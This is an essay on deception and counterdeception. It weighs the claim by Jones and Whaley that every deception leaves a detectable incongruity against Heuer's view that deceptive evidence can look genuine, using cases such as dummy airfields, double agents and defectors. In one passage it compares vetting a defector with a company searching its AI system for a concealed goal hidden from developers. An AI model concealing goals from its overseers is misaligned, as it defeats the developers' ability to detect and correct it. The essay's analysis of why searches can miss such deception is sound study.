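# Whether Deceptions Inevitably Leave Detectable Incongruities

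## Deception, counterdeception and the disputed claim

Deception is an act meant to make someone believe something false, by hiding what is real, showing what is false, or both. Generals, spies, swindlers and stage magicians all practise it. Counterdeception is detecting and seeing through an adversary's deceptions. Some writers on counterdeception hold that every deception leaves a flaw that a good enough observer could find, because no false account can agree with the whole of reality. Others reply that a false account often looks just like a true one to the people who have to judge it, and that true accounts are full of oddities too.

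Barton Whaley, an American historian of stratagem, said that William R. Harris coined the word "counterdeception" in 1968 while the two men were brainstorming in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Cyber Counterdeception*, a chapter on computer security from the research organisation MITRE, quotes his account. Stech and Elsässer (2004) remarked in *Midway Revisited* that there are many historical accounts of military deception, but few of its detection and even fewer working theories of detection.

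### Hiding the real and showing the false

The National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991), a review of psychological research, defines deception broadly as manipulating appearances so that they convey a false reality. A person can do this without lying, for example by staying silent or by moving objects such as tents. A true statement can also be deceptive if the speaker expects the listener to take it for a lie.

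Writers on military deception still classify its methods using a scheme from Bell and Whaley's *Cheating and Deception* (1982). The scheme divides deception into hiding and showing, with three forms of each. J. Bowyer Bell, who studied insurgencies, and Whaley developed it in 1979 after finding that almost nobody except magicians had examined how deception works in general.

The simplest way to hide something is masking, which makes it blend into its surroundings or disappear. Soviet submarines were noisy enough for American listeners to track, so the Soviet navy once moved one from Murmansk to Cuba underneath a merchant ship, and this worked for some time. Repackaging disguises the real thing as something else. Chinese forces entering the Korean War called their corps "divisions" and their divisions "regiments", which made the intervention look smaller than it was. Dazzling is used when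 the other side already knows the thing is there and the deceiver can only confuse the details. When General Patton's Third Army turned north to relieve Bastogne in 1944, his planners knew that radio traffic would reveal the move, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

Among the methods of showing something false, mimicking copies one or more features of something real. A family in Toronto cut off a dead pensioner's thumb, preserved it in formaldehyde, and kept endorsing his monthly cheques with the print until a door-to-door survey exposed them in 1979. Inventing produces something false that need not copy a particular original. During the siege of Ragusa in 1171, the Venetians put up a dummy fort where it appeared to threaten the defenders. Decoying adds a false alternative to draw attention away from the real one, as when a quarterback in American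 football looks left and runs right.

Bell and Whaley add that all showing involves hiding, since showing something false means covering something true, whereas hiding almost never involves showing. Whaley was stricter in an article of the same year. As the National Research Council summarises it, he held that every deception combines a form of hiding with a form of showing, which gives nine types, and he reported that he could place every trick from an exhaustive list of magic tricks in one of the nine. The Council pointed out that independent judges had yet to try sorting the same tricks. A quiz in Bell and Whaley's book gives some reason for doubt, because its answer key classes the soldiers in *Macbeth* who carry branches from Birnam Wood as masking for as long as nobody sees them, and as dazzling once they begin to march. The scheme is probably better as a vocabulary than as a proof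 that no other kind of deception exists. People still use it as a vocabulary, and Pappa and Dirie (2025) took it as the starting point for designing deceptions in computer security.

According to the book, a deceiver normally copies only as many features as the deception needs, because each one takes effort. A hat on a stick reproduces a single feature of a soldier, which is enough to draw a sniper's fire. The Toronto family also reproduced a single feature of a pensioner, and their deception failed when a survey called for more. At the other extreme, an identical twin who sits his brother's exam shares every feature with him except his identity.

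A more extreme case is the dormant spy, who takes an ordinary job and may wait years for a secret controller to contact him. Bell and Whaley call him truly invisible unless he or his controller gives him away, because he is exactly what he appears to be, except for what he may do later. This case challenges the claim that every deception can be caught, and it is hard to reconcile with the position for which Whaley is known.

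### Cover stories, controlled sources and defectors

A cover story is the false account that a deceiver wants the target to believe. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) lists several ways to convey it: public and private statements by officials, leaks to journalists, double agents, and false signals fed to an opponent's technical sensors.

A double agent is a spy who pretends to work for one intelligence service while another directs him. British intelligence created double agents in the Second World War by "turning" captured German agents, who kept reporting to Germany under British direction. A double agent is one kind of controlled source, meaning any source whose reports the adversary determines. A newspaper editor who prints what a hostile government feeds him can be a controlled source without knowing it.

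A defector leaves his own side and offers the other side what he knows. He is bona fide if he is what he claims to be and the adversary does not control him. Every service that receives a defector has to consider the alternative, that his old service sent him with a cover story.

Deceivers can also correct their work as they go. The National Research Council describes a scheme, credited to the CIA officer James Angleton, in which an "outside" person poses as an informant and supplies false information. An "inside" person, usually an agent who has spent years infiltrating the target's organisation, reports how the target is receiving it. The deceiver then adjusts the story until it fits what the target believes or would like to believe. If the target notices and discusses a flaw, the deceiver may therefore have removed it by the next report, which makes a live intelligence deception harder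 to examine than a forged document.

### Anomalies and incongruities

An anomaly is an observation that departs from what the observer expected, whatever its cause. An incongruity, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing, is a mismatch with reality, or within the deceiver's story, that exists because of the deception. In October 1956, just before Israel's Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan ordered a reconnaissance patrol to wear Bedouin sandals made in Hebron so that its footprints would look like those of ordinary Arab smugglers. If one soldier had kept his boots on, his print among the sandal prints would have been an incongruity, and it would also have been an anomaly to an Egyptian tracker who found it.

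Suppose instead that no patrol had come and a real smuggler had bought army-surplus boots. The tracker would have found the same print and been just as surprised, but there would have been no incongruity, because the man was the smuggler he seemed to be. An incongruity can also exist without anyone observing an anomaly, as when the wind covers a soldier's boot print before anyone passes.

"Anomaly" describes how an observation strikes somebody, while "incongruity" describes its origin. The tracker has only the print, so calling it an incongruity assumes that there is a deception, which is what he is trying to find out.

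Practitioners use "anomaly" and "incongruity" interchangeably. On the podcast SpyCast (2022), Bill Parquette described a committee that looks for foreign deception and spoke of an analyst who notices "an anomaly or an incongruity" and follows it through. This is harmless in conversation, but in an argument about whether deceptions always leave incongruities, it lets someone move from the easily established claim that a defector's story contains anomalies to the claim that it contains incongruities, which amounts to calling him a fraud.

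### Jones, Whaley and Heuer

Reginald Victor Jones was an English physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry in the Second World War and worked out how German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. He also studied practical jokes seriously. *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) describes his 1957 article on their relevance to physics, in which he argued that humour and physics both depend on analogy and incongruity. In his war memoir, he wrote that the object of a practical joke is to create an incongruity. Some later writers credit him with the idea of catching deceptions by looking for incongruities.

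Whaley came to the study of deception through history. He wrote his dissertation on the 1941 German invasion of the Soviet Union, compiled a very large study of stratagem and surprise in war, and insisted that magicians knew more about deception than anyone else.

Richards Heuer spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer before he moved to the agency's analytical side in 1975 and began studying how analysts reach their judgments. The CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, traces that interest partly to his philosophy degree and partly to a bitter quarrel inside the agency over whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine.

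Jones and Whaley are the chief defenders of the inevitability claim, which is that every deception leaves at least one incongruity that a suitable observer could detect. They reason that an imitation cannot match its original in every respect. *Cyber Counterdeception* reports that both men think the analyst has an advantage over the deceiver, but that others disagree, including Scot Macdonald, who thinks new technologies and channels generally favour the deceiver.

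Heuer disagrees too, arguing in his article that the deceiver has "a clear advantage" because people fit new information to what they already believe and explain away whatever does not fit. He also warns that analysts who look for deception tend to see it where there is none.

Taken literally, these positions can both be true. The inevitability claim concerns what incongruities exist and what somebody could in principle detect, while Heuer wrote about what analysts actually recognise. He reported that some kind of warning was present in every historical case of surprise or deception that Whaley had collected, and that the targets were usually fooled anyway. In practice, the two sides disagree about what to conclude from a search that finds nothing.

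### What a clean search is worth

An intelligence service that has questioned a defector for months and found nothing wrong with his story must decide how far to trust him. A company faces a similar decision when it has searched one of its AI systems and found no concealed goal, meaning one that guides the system's behaviour but that the system hides from its developers.

The dispute affects how far a service can trust the defectors it clears. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every hundred defectors are sent by a hostile service, and that the interrogators never accuse an honest one. If false stories reliably contain flaws, and the interrogators are good enough to catch nine of the ten, they will clear ninety honest defectors and one false one. The chance that a cleared defector is false falls from 10% to about 1%, and the service can reasonably relax. If false stories mostly hold together,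 and the same interrogators catch only two of the ten, they will clear ninety honest defectors and eight false ones. The chance is then about 8%, so months of questioning have barely reduced it.

The inevitability claim alone does not justify the better figure. It implies only that a suitable observer could detect a flaw, and the interrogators may lack the records that would contradict the story or the expertise to see what is wrong with it. A clean search is reassuring only if a deception would have left a flaw and this particular search would have had a good chance of finding it.

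Detection also has to come in time to be useful. Bell and Whaley note that most battlefield commanders need their illusions to last only for a while, whereas whoever forged the Donation of Constantine, a medieval document in which the emperor supposedly entrusted Rome to the popes, presumably hoped that people would believe it for ever. People did believe it for centuries. A flaw that a historian finds long afterwards supports the inevitability claim but does not help defenders who needed to find it before the attack.

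Believing the claim can itself mislead a searcher. Someone who is certain that a false story must contain a flaw, and who already suspects the person telling it, can treat every clean result as a reason to look harder, until some innocent anomaly turns up. It is hard to know how often suspicion goes wrong in this way because, as Heuer observed, historians are less likely to study deceptions that never happened than ones that succeeded. In one case he gave, Israeli military intelligence judged in November 1977 that President Sadat's announced intention to visit Jerusalem was most likely a deception to mask Egyptian preparations for an attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

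## The argument that every deception leaves an incongruity

Jones came to his view of deception through telephone hoaxes. In one that he liked to recount, a caller posing as a telephone engineer persuades a man with a doctorate to lower his telephone into a bucket of water. Because the victim can only hear him, the caller need only sound like an engineer for a few minutes. In person, he would also have needed overalls, tools, a van and some knowledge of the wiring. Jones concluded that a counterfeit is easiest to expose when somebody examines it through several channels at once. Whaley later called this the Law of Multiple Sensors.

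### Jones on spoofing and unmasking

Jones's theory covers both "spoofing", getting an opponent to accept an imitation, and "unmasking", seeing through one. He held that an imitation can be perfect only if it is the real thing. A plywood fighter that matched a real one in every respect would fly and shoot, and would therefore be a fighter. Any other imitation differs from a real fighter in some way, and an observer who examines it in enough ways has a chance of finding the difference. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, Jones (1995), speaking at CIA headquarters in 1993, referred his audience to his books *Most Secret War* and *Reflections on Intelligence* for most of what he had to say about intelligence.

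Jones also gave practical advice, which Stech and Elsässer summarise. Analysts who find something odd should examine it through other kinds of source, such as photographs, intercepted signals and published material, and at both finer and coarser resolution. They should compare more than averages, because a forger who gets the average right may still produce figures that vary too little, or in the wrong direction. They should also look for "experiments", meaning natural or planned events that force the enemy to reveal more. These checks increase the number of ways an imitation has to match its original.

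### Whaley and Busby's rules

Whaley turned the idea into a rule. Porter's *Toward practical cyber counter deception* credits the rule to Whaley and Jones together and quotes it as follows: "Creating a deception simultaneously creates all the clues (incongruities) needed for its detection." Whaley added a corollary that every deception creates at least two incongruities, one in what the deceiver hides and one in what he shows in its place.

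Under Whaley's rule, the deceiver supplies all the clues anyone needs. This is stronger than the inevitability claim, which requires only one detectable incongruity. A single boot print among sandal prints is a clue, but it might not convince a careful tracker that an army patrol had passed, and Jones's reasoning about imitations doesn't imply that the clues will add up to a convincing case.

The corollary depends on Whaley's view that every deception both hides and shows. If a general pretends to have moved a squadron from the north to the south, there are two places to look for an incongruity, because the aircraft in the south are plywood and the real ones are still somewhere in the north. If a deceiver hides something and shows nothing in its place, only the hiding supports the corollary.

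Whaley developed the theory further with Jeffrey Busby, a magician, in an essay called "Detecting Deception". They studied forty-six kinds of detective and reported that all but one used the same general procedures. The more successful detections seemed to depend on intuitive methods, especially "indirect thinking", and they believed analysts could learn most of these methods on the job. They concluded that deception is always detectable in theory and often in practice.

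The survey supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. It shows how people detect deceptions when they succeed. People who investigate deception in any field know little about the deceptions they missed, so studying their methods cannot show that those deceptions were also detectable.

Stech and Elsässer call the result "Congruity Theory" and the "Ombudsman Method", and value it as a guide to collecting the kinds of data likely to contain anomalies. They make it the first part of a four-part procedure. Analysts then use Jones's theory to help decide whether an anomaly is due to deception or a fault in collection, and Heuer's method of competing hypotheses to connect it to rival explanations. Finally, they test the deception hypothesis with a model by Johnson and colleagues of how auditors detect fraud.

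### The burden of consistency

The reasoning behind the inevitability claim can be set out in four lines:

1. Facts agree with one another, so a true account agrees with all of them without anybody arranging it.
2. A false account does not get this agreement for free. The deceiver has to make the evidence fit it, one item at a time.
3. The deceiver cannot know about every channel through which evidence travels, let alone control them all.
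4. Therefore some piece of evidence will not fit, and somebody who examines it could notice.

A defence lawyer gives an example in *A framework for quashing deflection and plausibility mirages*. A client whose phone was at the crime scene might say that someone had stolen it that day. Phones do get stolen, so the excuse is plausible if one considers only that fact. But if the phone also spent the day at the places the client regularly goes, the thief must have followed the client's routine, and each further fact of this kind requires another coincidence.

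Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Strategic Denial and Deception*, Roy Godson and James Wirtz write that a deception campaign needs many departments and agencies to act coherently, and that public statements, press articles and messages on the internet all have to support the false story. The deceiver also has to stop accurate information from reaching the target. In *Deception Recognition* (2010), a paper for the US Naval War College, McPherson writes that a deception story must be believable, verifiable, consistent and executable. Making the story verifiable is awkward for the deceiver, because he has to give the target something to check, and the target may check other things too.

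The argument explains well why large deceptions are difficult, but each of its steps needs qualification. Although facts agree with one another, honest people's reports of them often conflict, because people misremember and exaggerate. Heuer gives this as one reason to distrust anomalies.

The claim that a deceiver has to make every item fit is also too strong. Most successful lies are mostly true. A defector who describes his real childhood, career and colleagues, and lies only about who sent him, has to arrange very little, because the true parts already agree with the records. The deceiver's work grows with the number of facts that would have been different if the lie were true, and a well-chosen lie keeps that number small.

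No government controls every channel, but it does not follow that every deception leaves an incongruity. An uncontrolled channel exposes a deception only if it carries something that would have been different had the story been true. If a general lies about where he will attack, he does not control a neutral newspaper's weather reports, but they would not help the enemy detect the lie. The argument needs the further premise that at least one channel outside the deceiver's control carries evidence that his story is false. This is very likely when the story is large and many people are watching, but there is no general reason why it must always be so.

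A reader of the lawyer's essay, also published as *How to Corner Liars*, defended the stronger view, commenting that truth is the only thing consistent with itself and with observations. That is true if "observations" means every observation anyone could ever make, but not if it means only those already made, since two detectives can hold different theories that both fit all the evidence in the file. A commenter in the same discussion objected that few lies have a flaw as convenient as the one in the essay's main example, a chocolate allergy. The reply was that the example was meant to be unrealistically convenient.

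### A dummy airfield

Suppose a general wants his enemy to believe that forty fighters are stationed at an airfield in the south. They are really in the north.

A general can fake an airfield fairly easily if the enemy can only see it from a reconnaissance aircraft flying high and fast. He needs a flat strip of the right length, some huts, and forty plywood fighters parked at plausible distances from each other. A second flight makes the deception harder, because real fighters move about and somebody will have to push the plywood ones around at night. If the enemy has better cameras, he needs oil stains and tyre marks too. A coarser photograph of the whole district might show that no road or railway brings fuel to the airfield.

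If the enemy has radar covering the area, the general adds wire mesh or metal reflectors, because plywood reflects radio waves differently from metal. The bigger problem is that a real base with forty fighters sends aircraft up on most days, and radar would show them taking off. He must either keep real aircraft there to fly or find a way to explain the lack of flights.

Finally, if the enemy can listen to radio traffic, the general needs operators who talk like pilots and controllers, using the right call signs and asking about the weather. The number of flights they discuss has to match the number on the enemy's radar. If the operators talk about thirty take-offs on a day when the radar shows four, each channel may look normal by itself, and the enemy will find the mismatch only by comparing them. Jones's advice about variation also applies here. A real base might send ten messages on a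 foggy day and two hundred during a raid. Operators with a quota may send about sixty every day, which is a realistic average but lacks the variation of a real base.

The enemy can also run one of Jones's experiments by sending a few bombers towards the airfield to see whether any fighters come up to meet them.

The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of channels. Three channels form three pairs, while ten form forty-five. If the general has a 95% chance of making any one pair agree, and the chances are independent, he has about an 86% chance of making all three pairs agree, but only about a 10% chance with forty-five. Each added channel lowers his chance of making every pair agree, but never to zero.

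The chances are unlikely to be independent, though. If the general's staff all work from a single timetable of imaginary flights, the channels can agree for the same reason they would at a real airfield, but one error in the timetable would spoil several of them at once. Deceivers can make consistency easier by planning centrally, but doing so lets more people into the secret.

*Deception for the Cyber Defender*, a guide for people who protect computer networks, describes a maxim called "Jones' Dilemma", under which deception becomes harder as the target gains more sources that can confirm what is real. American military doctrine adds that the more of those sources the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe the deception. Extra sources therefore help the target only if the deceiver doesn't control all of them. Five sources that the deceiver controls are worse for the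 target than one, because their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

If the enemy keeps adding channels, the general may find that the cheapest way to make the airfield appear genuine on all of them is to build a proper runway and fly real fighters from it. His imitation has then become the real thing, as Jones said a perfect one must. The general can still deceive the enemy into expecting the main attack from the south, but the deception now concerns only how he intends to use the airfield.

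### Four steps to catching a deception

For an observer to catch a deception by an incongruity, the incongruity must exist, it must reach the observer, it must differ from innocent anomalies, and the observer must notice it and act on it. The burden of consistency is a reason to expect the first condition to hold, but it does not guarantee the others. Even if every dummy airfield had a flaw, and each of the other three conditions held independently half the time, the enemy would catch only one in eight.

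An incongruity can fail to reach the observer for ordinary reasons. Cloud may cover the airfield on the day the plywood fighters blow over, or the general may have put the airfield beyond radar range. Deceivers also try to keep incongruities from reaching the observer, since keeping accurate information from the target is half of the task that Godson and Wirtz describe.

An incongruity, if there is one, may look innocent. Real airfields, for example, stand idle when fuel runs short or the runway floods. In satellite navigation, the problem can be measured. An attacker can broadcast false satellite signals that lead a vehicle's receiver to calculate the wrong position, and engineers try to catch this by looking for discrepancies in the signals it picks up. GPS World published tests of one such method using data from city driving with no attack. The method still produced large discrepancies,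 especially among tall buildings, which block and reflect the signals. To avoid false alarms, the engineers had to set the alarm at the largest discrepancy they had seen without an attack. An attacker whose false signals cause a smaller discrepancy will therefore not set it off, even though the receiver has recorded the discrepancy.

Stech and Elsässer describe a similar difficulty for intelligence analysts. In a single image, fog that hides a ship may look the same as smoke the enemy has laid to hide it. In a single report, an agent who invents a story to earn more money looks just like a double agent. Stech and Elsässer recommend looking across many observations, because accidents and petty lies follow no consistent pattern from one source to another, whereas a centrally planned deception should be highly consistent across time, events and sensors. Their advice is sensible but nearly the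 opposite of Whaley's. An analyst who follows it treats unusual agreement as the warning sign, and so needs to know how inconsistent honest evidence normally is.

An analyst must also draw the right conclusion from the incongruity. Stech and Elsässer list the ways analysts fail to do this. They miss the odd detail, dismiss it as irrelevant, blame it on a gap in collection or a processing error, or accept that it is odd but never connect it to deception. *Deception for the Cyber Defender* asks network defenders whether they assume a broken sensor or a deception when two sources disagree. Usually a sensor has broken, so it is reasonable to assume so, and a deceiver can rely on that assumption.

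Porter offers some evidence that detection often fails at these later steps. Whaley thought that computers, being good at spotting incongruities, could alert analysts to suspicious patterns. Software that flags unusual behaviour on networks is now common, but Porter observes that strategic deception on networks remains rife and is in many ways increasingly effective.

Adding a channel, such as a second sensor, gives an incongruity another way to reach the observer, but it also has faults of its own and adds innocent anomalies, which makes it harder to tell which mismatches come from deception. Whether a given mismatch should raise suspicion depends on how much more often it occurs with deception than without it, and the argument from consistency has no bearing on that.

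### Cases that strain the argument

Jones's argument is about imitations, and not every deception involves one. *Evaluating truthfulness* (2014), an overview of how interviewers assess credibility, distinguishes several types of lie, including falsification, concealment, the "incorrect inference dodge" and telling the truth falsely. Falsification, in which the liar presents something untrue, is the only type that Jones's argument clearly fits.

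A witness can conceal a visit by describing the rest of his evening accurately and leaving the visit out. Everything he says is true, so it agrees with the records without any effort on his part, and there is no false item to compare with a real one. An investigator could still learn of the visit from a neighbour or a taxi receipt, but she would then be finding the hidden thing itself, much as she might have if the witness had said nothing. Large physical objects are hard to conceal because they disturb their surroundings. A buried tank, for example, leaves tracks and loose earth. Something that leaves little behind, such as a conversation or a loyalty, is much easier to hide.

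The incorrect inference dodge uses true statements to produce a false belief. In a story about Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, his pursuers came upon his boat without recognising him and asked where Athanasius was. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. His answer was true, so comparing it with other evidence would not have revealed a conflict. The pursuers wrongly concluded that the man in front of them was somebody else, and they could have discovered this error only by examining their own reasoning. There was an incongruity between his face and their belief, but they could not notice it because they did not know what Athanasius looked like.

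Stories about intentions are even harder to check. If a government announces that its troops are on the border for an exercise, the troops, tents and fuel lorries are all real, and an exercise would need most of them. An invasion might also need things such as field hospitals and stocks of blood, and their arrival would count against the story. But a government can remove that difference by holding very large exercises or by sending field hospitals to earlier ones. Every observation available outside the headquarters is then equally probable whether the government is planning an exercise or an invasion. The evidence that could settle the question exists only in the minds and papers of a few people.

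Intentions also change. A leader who sincerely intends to hold an exercise on Monday but decides on Thursday to invade has deceived nobody on Monday. An observer with a complete record of Monday's troop movements could not tell him from a leader who was lying. When a lying leader's troops cross the border, the invasion contradicts his story, and a defender of the inevitability claim can count that as an incongruity, but it comes too late to help the invaded country.

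The last difficult case is a target who receives information only through channels that the deceiver controls, such as a prisoner whose captors print his newspapers and choose his visitors. The captors only have to keep their story consistent with itself, not with the world, and careful novelists manage that for hundreds of pages. More checking would not help the prisoner, because everything he could check comes from his captors.

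The psychologist Paul Ekman begins *Telling Lies* (1992) with a remark by the sociologist Erving Goffman, who thought that if nothing looks wrong about a situation that isn't genuine, somebody has probably faked all of it. The remark is hard to use, since nothing looks wrong about a completely honest situation either. But it identifies the problem for Whaley's rule. A partial fake creates mismatches with the rest of the world. As the fake grows to include everything the target can see, the mismatches move to its edges, where the target cannot look.

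None of these cases refutes the inevitability claim outright, because in each one somebody could detect the deception. A neighbour saw the witness, a bystander knew the bishop's face, a staff officer has read the invasion order, and anyone outside the prison can buy a real newspaper. But the suitable observer is now a person who happens to know the truth already, which makes the claim much less interesting.

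### Is the claim trivial?

A critic can go further and argue that the claim may be true only by definition. A fake must differ from the real thing in some way, and a false story must disagree with at least one fact. If "incongruity" covers any such difference, and "suitable observer" covers anyone who could know of it, then every deception leaves a detectable incongruity because of what the words mean, and nobody could learn anything about defectors or airfields from the claim.

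The philosopher Nelson Goodman discusses a similar problem in *Languages of Art* (1968). He asks the reader to imagine Rembrandt's *Lucretia* next to a perfect imitation. X-rays and chemical analysis have established which is which, but nobody can tell them apart merely by looking. Goodman argues that which one is the original still makes an aesthetic difference, even to a viewer who sees no difference today. Knowing that one is a forgery is evidence that there may be a difference the viewer can learn to see, and it gives him a reason to look now as training for seeing it.

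Goodman's example was Han van Meegeren, whose forged Vermeers convinced leading experts in the 1930s. Goodman thought even a layman could now tell them from the real ones. The paintings had not changed, but once people knew they were van Meegeren's, they could group them, see what they had in common, and compare them with genuine Vermeers. Before that, experts had learned what a Vermeer looked like partly from the forgeries, so each one they accepted made the next easier to accept. An intelligence service that uses one false defector's reports to check another's is in a similar position.

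Goodman was writing about the experience of art, but his answer can be adapted as a reply to the charge of triviality. An incongruity can be detectable even if no one can detect it yet. If a fake differs physically from the original, a better instrument or a better-trained eye may one day pick up the difference. This is a claim about the world that could have been false, and it gives a museum a reason to keep a doubtful painting and an intelligence service a reason to keep recordings of an interrogation.

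This reply keeps the claim from being trivial but creates other problems. Goodman said only that there may be a difference that one can learn to perceive, whereas the inevitability claim requires one every time. No failure to find a difference could refute the claim, because its defender can always say that the right instrument does not exist yet. The reply also works best for things that last. Investigators can re-examine a painting when the chemistry improves, but not a remark that nobody recorded or an airfield that the army dismantled in the same month. Van Meegeren's forgeries became easy to recognize after he confessed in 1945, but it is less clear how quickly anyone would have learned to recognize them otherwise.

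Goodman's book helps to explain a further problem that computers create. He distinguished arts such as painting, in which even the most exact copy is not the original, from arts such as literature, in which any correctly spelled copy of a poem is a genuine instance of the poem. Computer files resemble poems in this respect. If a hacker uses another group's program unaltered, he has the real program, and no instrument will find a difference between the copies. Jones's principle that a perfect imitation must be the real thing still holds, but it no longer reassures anyone, because making the real thing now takes no effort.

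Porter criticizes Whaley, arguing that the methods of military counterdeception assume a physical world with limited resources, where a deceiver either leaves evidence that does not fit or fails to simulate all the physical properties of what he imitates. In cyberspace, Porter writes, resources are effectively limitless. He adds that the more training and experience analysts have in detecting deception, the less suited they may be to detecting it there.

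That may be too pessimistic. The copied program is identical to the original, but an attack using it differs from one by its first owner, because it happens at a particular time, from particular machines, against a victim whom the first owner may have had no reason to attack. In 2018, the malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics carried an exact copy of a hidden data header from a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the header did not fit the rest of the program, since it described an older set of programming tools than the one used to produce the malware, and concluded that somebody had planted it.

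Porter looks for evidence in a resource that hackers cannot duplicate at will. He recommends that analysts ask how large and well organised a group would have to be to carry out the operation.

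## Heuer's argument that deceptive evidence can look genuine

Jones and Whaley studied the flaws that deceivers leave behind, while Heuer studied the people who try to find them and was less hopeful. He argued that analysts should not expect a well-made deception to show obvious signs, that people explain away signs that conflict with what they already believe, and that honest behaviour also produces oddities through accident, error and coincidence. These claims concern different steps in catching a deception, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others, though readers often conflate them.

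### No evidence of deception

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, distinguishes unproven hypotheses, which lack supporting evidence, from disproved ones, which have positive evidence against them. He advises analysts to keep considering unproven hypotheses, because once they drop one they stop looking for evidence that might support it. His example is the hypothesis that an opponent is deceiving them. If the deception is well planned, he writes, "one should not expect to find evidence of it readily at hand", so a lack of evidence does not refute the hypothesis.

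Heuer used India's 1998 nuclear tests as an example. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer thought the analysts should also have considered whether India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations to avoid international pressure. That would have required comparing India's ability to hide the work with their own ability to detect it. He suggested that whenever analysts are tempted to write "there is no evidence that", they should ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true.

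This claim involves both whether an incongruity exists and whether the observer sees it. Heuer's phrase "readily at hand" fits the second question much better. A country hiding an underground test still has to dig a shaft and bring scientists to the site, so there is something to find even if no satellite passes over at the right moment. Heuer does not write that good deceptions have no flaws.

Some incongruities are hard to see because something is missing. For example, no informant reports that a fuel train failed to arrive at a dummy airfield. Heuer describes an experiment in which the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave experienced mechanics a diagram with seven groups of reasons why a car might not start, and asked them to divide a hundred failures among the groups. Other mechanics got a diagram that lacked three of the groups. They should have moved all the failures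 from the missing groups into "all other problems", but they raised that figure by only half as much as needed. People who were not mechanics did worse. Heuer concluded in his 1981 article that planners of a deception can worry less about what they leave out than about what they get wrong.

### Why leaks seldom spoil a deception

In the 1981 article, Heuer mainly argues that a deceiver who reinforces what the target already believes will seldom fail, even if some of the truth leaks out. This claim concerns the last step, where the observer must notice the incongruity and act on it. Heuer assumes that incongruities exist and that the target receives some of them.

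Heuer bases his argument on experimental psychology. People tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is vague, as intelligence evidence usually is. First impressions also persist. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people pictures that came gradually into focus, and those who started with a very blurred version found the picture harder to recognise even after it became clearer. Analysts are often in a similar position, because they start on a new problem when evidence is thin and decision makers want an interpretation within two or three days. Once an analyst has put his interpretation in writing, he and his organisation have a stake in it.

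Later evidence arrives in small pieces, so an analyst can easily fit each odd report into his existing view. If he had seen all the odd reports together, he might have changed his mind. Heuer cites the American inquiry into intelligence before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which analysts said they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never examined the accumulated evidence as a whole.

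People also go on believing things after they learn that the evidence was false. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told them at random that they were doing well or badly. Even after the psychologists admitted that the scores meant nothing, the participants still thought they were good or bad at the task. One participant had attributed her supposed success to her empathetic personality and to reading a novelist who committed suicide. Heuer suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that such an explanation stays in the mind after the fact it explained turns out to be false. Similarly, an intelligence officer who learns that the enemy controls one of his agents may keep the beliefs he formed from the agent's reports by telling himself that the reports were true anyway, or that the accusation is false.

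The most extreme example in the 1981 article comes from the double agents Britain ran against Germany. British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that the Germans would trust the others more. It had him do things that should have given him away, but however blatant they were, the Germans refused to believe that he was no longer loyal. The British made sure that the incongruities existed and reached the Germans, so the failure to detect the deception must have come after the Germans received them.

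The Germans may not have failed because of the cognitive biases that interested Heuer. His source, *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), is an official report by an Oxford don who helped to run the agents. Masterman mentions "the gullibility and the inefficiency" of some branches of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, which could explain much of the failure without any appeal to psychology. He also shows how much the Germans depended on these agents. After France fell in 1940, Britain was largely cut off from the Continent, and the Germans had hardly any other spies there. A service with so few sources has a strong motive to keep trusting them. Some of the Germans' tolerance of blatant mistakes may even have been reasonable, since a loyal but careless amateur spy also makes them. Heuer conceded that it is difficult to show that a cognitive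 bias was the main cause of any particular historical misjudgement.

Heuer took the general pattern from Whaley's collection of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Of the attempted deceptions, 91% succeeded, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Whaley found some warning in every case, so these figures support the view that leaks seldom ruin a deception. They are weaker evidence that the target's beliefs made the difference. If both percentages describe the same set of deceptions, 21% did not exploit the target's beliefs. Only 9% of all the deceptions failed, so more than half of that 21% must have succeeded. The success rate may also be too high, since a collection of surprises is likely to leave out attacks that the victim saw coming.

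Whaley's warnings also count against any strong version of the claim that a good deception leaves nothing to find. An army preparing to attack has to move men and supplies, which is hard to hide. But historians knew where to look for the warnings the victim had missed because the attack had already happened. A spy nobody ever suspects does not appear in a collection like Whaley's, so the warnings are no evidence that he left traces.

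### Honest accidents

Heuer thought people underrate the role of accident. When a foreign government does something puzzling, observers look for a plan behind it, although the cause may be a blunder, a badly executed order, or a compromise between ministries with different aims. His book describes how wartime Londoners worked out theories about the pattern of German bombing and used them to decide where to live and when to take shelter. A later study found that the clusters of hits were close to what chance would produce.

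Analysts who look for a plan behind events often find deception an attractive explanation. It is orderly, and it accounts for contradictions that would otherwise look like confusion. It also suits what people like to believe about their enemies, and uncovering a deception makes an analyst appear shrewd. Heuer warns that analysts are therefore apt to mistake the inconsistent policy of a weak or divided government for duplicity.

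This claim is about whether an incongruity caused by deception differs from an innocent anomaly. A defector who gives two different dates for the same promotion may have a faulty cover story or just a poor memory. His interrogator is in the same position as the tracker who found the boot print.

Ten cases in Whaley's collection provide a small test of how well people tell false evidence from true. In each case, an enemy obtained detailed plans before an intended attack. Five sets of plans were fabricated and five were genuine. The enemy accepted all five fabrications and rejected four of the five genuine sets, so it judged correctly in one case out of ten.

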